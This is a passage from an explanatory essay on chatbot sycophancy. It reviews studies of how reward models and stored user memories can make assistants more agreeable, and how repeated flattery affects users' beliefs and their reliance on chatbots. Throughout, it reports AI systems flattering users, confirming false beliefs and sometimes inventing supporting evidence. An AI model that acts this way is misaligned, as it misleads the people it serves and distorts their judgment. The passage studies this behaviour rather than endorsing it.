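If users favour such conversations, a reward model trained on human preferences might favour them too. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which ones were disempowering. The researchers then used best-of-N selection with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

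Selecting harder barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. For comparison, the researchers included one selector that always avoided such answers and another that always chose them, which showed that the rate could have fallen or risen. In terms of the earlier formulas, the covariance between disempowerment and an answer's rank was close to zero.

This is better than one would expect from the thumbs ratings alone. Anthropic's preference model apparently didn't pass on all of users' enthusiasm, perhaps because it was also meant to favor honesty and harmlessness. But it didn't reduce the disempowering answers that the policy already gave, either. The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on nearly identical answers, and this noise would hide a small effect in either direction.

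### A fast loop without retraining

A chatbot can adapt to one person without further training. Before each reply, it processes the conversation so far, including the user's claims and any points it has already agreed with. Many products also keep a memory of earlier chats, usually as short notes about the user, and add these to the prompt of a new conversation. The model's parameters stay the same, but the changed input can produce a more agreeable answer.

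Suppose the would-be café owner mentions on Monday that the plan feels right. The chatbot agrees, and the product stores a note that the user is committed to opening a café. On Thursday the same model, without any retraining, reads the note and discusses where to rent space instead of asking whether the plan makes sense. The owner takes this as another sign that the plan is sound and speaks about it more confidently next time. This loop takes days, or even minutes, while a loop that runs through training can't finish before the next model release. The faster loop also runs separately for each user, as it does in Kalimeris's recommender.

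How much a chatbot's agreement changes a user's belief depends on how much evidence the user thinks it provides. Suppose a user thinks a suspicion has a 20% chance of being true, and that the chatbot is twice as likely to confirm a true suspicion as a false one. Each confirmation doubles the odds, so five raise them from 1:4 to 8:1, and the user becomes 89% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the suspicion was true, its replies contained no information and the probability should still be 20%.

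*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops this idea by simulating a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability while an agreeing chatbot supplies confirming evidence, some of which it may have made up. The simulation shows that even a rational user can spiral into delusion. Real cases prompted the paper, and a group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 of them, but the simulation can't show how common they are.

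Several experiments have measured the chatbot's side of the interaction. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and gave them to models as context. Agreement usually increased, most of all when the context was a memory profile of the user, which raised it by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the context was synthetic and unrelated to the user. Length or familiarity alone may therefore make a model more agreeable, although Bhattacharjee's team found that a description of somebody else had little effect.

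The researchers also tested whether models adopted a user's point of view. This increased only when the model could accurately infer that view from the context. A model that infers the wrong view can't tailor its answers to the user's actual one, so better memory and better inference could both make this form of sycophancy worse.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with ordinary chat history across five models. The memory systems made models more likely to give a wrong answer that matched the user's belief. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from past conversations. A plausible reason is that extraction drops the doubts and corrections around a belief, so that "I wonder whether this is true" is recorded as something the user believes.

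These results give more reason to suspect that memory contributed to the GPT-4o episode. But like the tests by Bhattacharjee's team, they come from answers to a fixed context, so they don't show how far the loop goes.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had already done something unwise, so that agreeing with the user could do harm.

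By the end, people in the flattering group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from their chatbot as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The finding on social satisfaction comes from an exploratory measure and needs to be replicated.

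The shift towards the chatbot looks like a changed preference, but it appeared early and persisted through the three weeks, which doesn't fit a loop that keeps strengthening it. Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only feeling understood increased over time. It rose in the neutral group as well, though more steeply in the flattering one. People's mood after a conversation and their certainty stayed level or declined slightly. If flattery had been making people like flattery more, the other ratings should have risen too.

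Compared with the neutral group, the flattering group also showed no significant change in intellectual humility, and its members didn't rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. The inflated self-image that Rathje's team found after one conversation may therefore fade, or it may arise in political discussion but not in personal advice. The flattering group was more certain of its views than the challenged group, but not significantly more than the neutral one. This again suggests that challenge lowers certainty at least as much as flattery raises it.

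The lack of growth is limited evidence because the researchers reset the chat history after every conversation. The chatbot couldn't remember users between conversations, so the fast loop could run only within a single session. The trial shows how repeated flattery affects people when it doesn't adapt to them, but commercial products increasingly have memory.

Other long trials have mostly measured well-being. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may also seek out chatbots. Sharma and colleagues cite two further randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. These results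 don't show whether people's views or tastes changed, since someone can grow fonder of flattery without feeling better or worse.

### Whether changed users approve more

People tend to approve of agreement. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 500 people each had short conversations with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot was the choice of 54.6%. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

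If the other two chatbots split the remaining choices equally, this corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.9 over each. That is much larger than the lead of at most 0.24 in Anthropic's older preference data, which covered all kinds of requests. So the approval a company collects on personal advice could be substantially tilted before any chatbot has changed anyone's taste.

None of these studies measured whether the changes in users affect what they later approve of. In Cheng's study, participants who got flattering replies ended up surer that they were right than those who met with disapproval did, and they also rated the replies higher. But both measurements came after the same conversation, so, as with Meta's hearts, people may have liked agreement just as much before it.

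We have no estimate of $b$, the term in Hardt's formula for repeated retraining that represents the part of the current tilt that reappears in the next round's ratings. Without one, we can't tell whether retraining only serves a taste that stays fixed or makes that taste stronger.

Ibrahim's team ran both parts of a suitable test, but on different people. They could have offered everyone the choice between three chatbots at the end of the three weeks, and checked whether the flattering group chose flattery more often than the neutral group. With about 340 people in each group, a difference of ten percentage points would probably have been distinguishable from chance. Repeating the choice a month later would show whether the change lasted, and running the trial with and without memory would show how much the fast loop adds.

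None of these studies asked participants for their opinion on a subject they hadn't discussed. The same kind of trial could test whether changed attitudes spread to other subjects. For example, researchers could have people discuss gun control with a validating chatbot, then ask them about immigration. Rathje's self-ratings give some reason to expect an effect, because people who feel better informed in general may become more certain about everything. Ibrahim's null result on self-ratings is a reason to doubt that the effect would last.
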